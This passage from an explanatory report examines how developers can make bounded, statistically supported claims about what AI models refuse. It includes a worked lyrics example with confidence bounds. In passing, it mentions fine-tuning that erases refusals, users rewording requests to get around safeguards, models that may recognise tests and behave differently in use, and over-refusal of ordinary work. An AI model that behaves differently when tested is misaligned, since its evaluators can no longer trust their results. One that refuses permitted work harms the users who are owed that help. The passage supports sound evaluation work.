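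Compute is also a poor guide to how refusals change. The Commission chose its threshold to identify large changes to a model in general, but in experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid most of the same Llama model's refusals. The Act has separate rules, on a later timetable, for those who supply or deploy AI systems in high-risk uses such as credit scoring, regardless of compute.

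A customer who changes a model's weights usually has to test the model again. The original developer's model card describes the weights before the change, and Khan and colleagues found in their audit of 100 models that testing the starting model was no substitute for testing the changed one. The customer also knows which requests its users will send, though it may have far less money for testing than the developer did.

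### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a company tells its customers that its general assistant refuses requests for song lyrics. As written, the claim covers every song, wording and future version, so one counterexample would make it false. To make a claim it could defend, the company tests the assistant and records the test conditions.

| Element | What the company records | What would void the claim |
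|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated version, with no customer fine-tuning | Any change to the weights |
| Category | Requests for the full lyrics of songs under copyright, in English | A wider category, or another language |
| Prompts | 1,500 different requests drawn at random from October 2026 traffic | A clear change in who uses the assistant or how they ask |
| Settings | The production system prompt, temperature 1.0, one response per prompt, first message of a conversation | A new system prompt, other sampling settings or a long conversation |
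| Other safeguards | Input and output filters off | Nothing, if filters only block responses |
| Failure | More than 20 consecutive words of the real lyrics | A stricter rule about what counts |
| Grader | A model that caught 90 of 100 known failures | A new grader, or responses of a new kind |

The grader flags three of the 1,500 responses, and people confirm all three. The measured rate is 0.2%, but the company has to allow for chance and for failures that the grader missed. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 97.5% confidence is about 0.58%. The grader's score of 90 out of 100 is also uncertain, and at the same confidence it might catch only 82% of failures. Dividing 0.58% by 0.82 gives an upper bound of about 0.7%. Each step has a 2.5% chance of error, so the combined bound holds with at least 95% confidence.

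The company can now write: "When a user of this version opens a conversation by asking in English for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, the model supplies more than 20 consecutive words of them at most 0.7% of the time. We are 95% confident in this estimate, which applies to requests like those of October 2026." If users send 5,000 such requests a day, this claim allows up to 35 failures a day before the filters act, while the original wording allowed none.

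Repeating the test each month with 1,500 new prompts would detect a rise from 0.2% to 1% about four times in five, but a rise to 0.4% only about one time in six. To detect smaller changes reliably, a customer would need a larger sample or would have to combine several months of results.

Once a model is fine-tuned, earlier tests no longer support a developer's claim about what it refuses. The developer can retest and make a new claim about the tuned weights, but that claim doesn't extend to another run on the same data. To make a claim about the training recipe, the developer would have to train the model with several random seeds and test each result.

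A category of refused requests can change while its name stays the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology after Anthropic retrained its biology classifier. A claim made in June that "the product blocks biology requests" would have needed a new definition of "biology requests" in August.

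### When a bounded claim is enough

For song lyrics, and for most requests that a business assistant should decline, a claim like this one is probably sufficient if the company keeps testing. A single failure does limited damage, and the company can find failures in its logs, compensate anyone harmed, or restore an older version. It can also decide whether a lower failure rate is worth blocking more harmless requests, which tends to happen as the rate is pushed towards zero. Sonnet 5's cybersecurity refusals and the first biology safeguards on Fable 5 are examples. A company that demanded certainty about every category would end up with an assistant that refused a lot of ordinary work.

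The argument assumes that harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of failures. For help with a biological weapon, one failure could matter more than all the successful refusals, and the company cannot take the information back once the user has it. Monitoring then helps only if it lets someone stop the user before they can act on the answer.

People seeking that kind of help are also especially likely to reword a request and try again, so an average over past traffic understates what they could obtain. OpenAI partly accounts for this by testing with adaptive attackers, though a determined person may do better or worse than the testers.

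Testing more prompts would lower the statistical bound, but the model may still recognise the test and behave differently in use, and the next version may still lose the refusals altogether, as the first GPT-6.2 variant did on SecureBio's benchmark. OpenAI made a similar point about its alignment tests in a September correction to the GPT-6 Astra card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

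People who consider layered safeguards sufficient can argue that nobody relies on refusals alone for such requests. This argument is strongest for a product like Fable, where separate classifiers block most dangerous subjects. It is weaker for trusted customers, because a provider may switch the classifiers off for them. SecureBio argues for keeping refusals in the model itself for this reason, and because someone might find a way around the classifiers.

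A developer could make its safety case much less sensitive to changes in refusals by assuming that the model refuses nothing and checking whether the remaining safeguards keep the risk acceptable. To measure what the model can do, OpenAI already gives SecureBio a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. Running the production classifiers on that variant's responses would show how much they catch without refusals. If the risk is acceptable under that assumption, a new version that refuses less does not invalidate the case. Otherwise, the case depends on refusals, which the developer has to measure again after every change to the weights.
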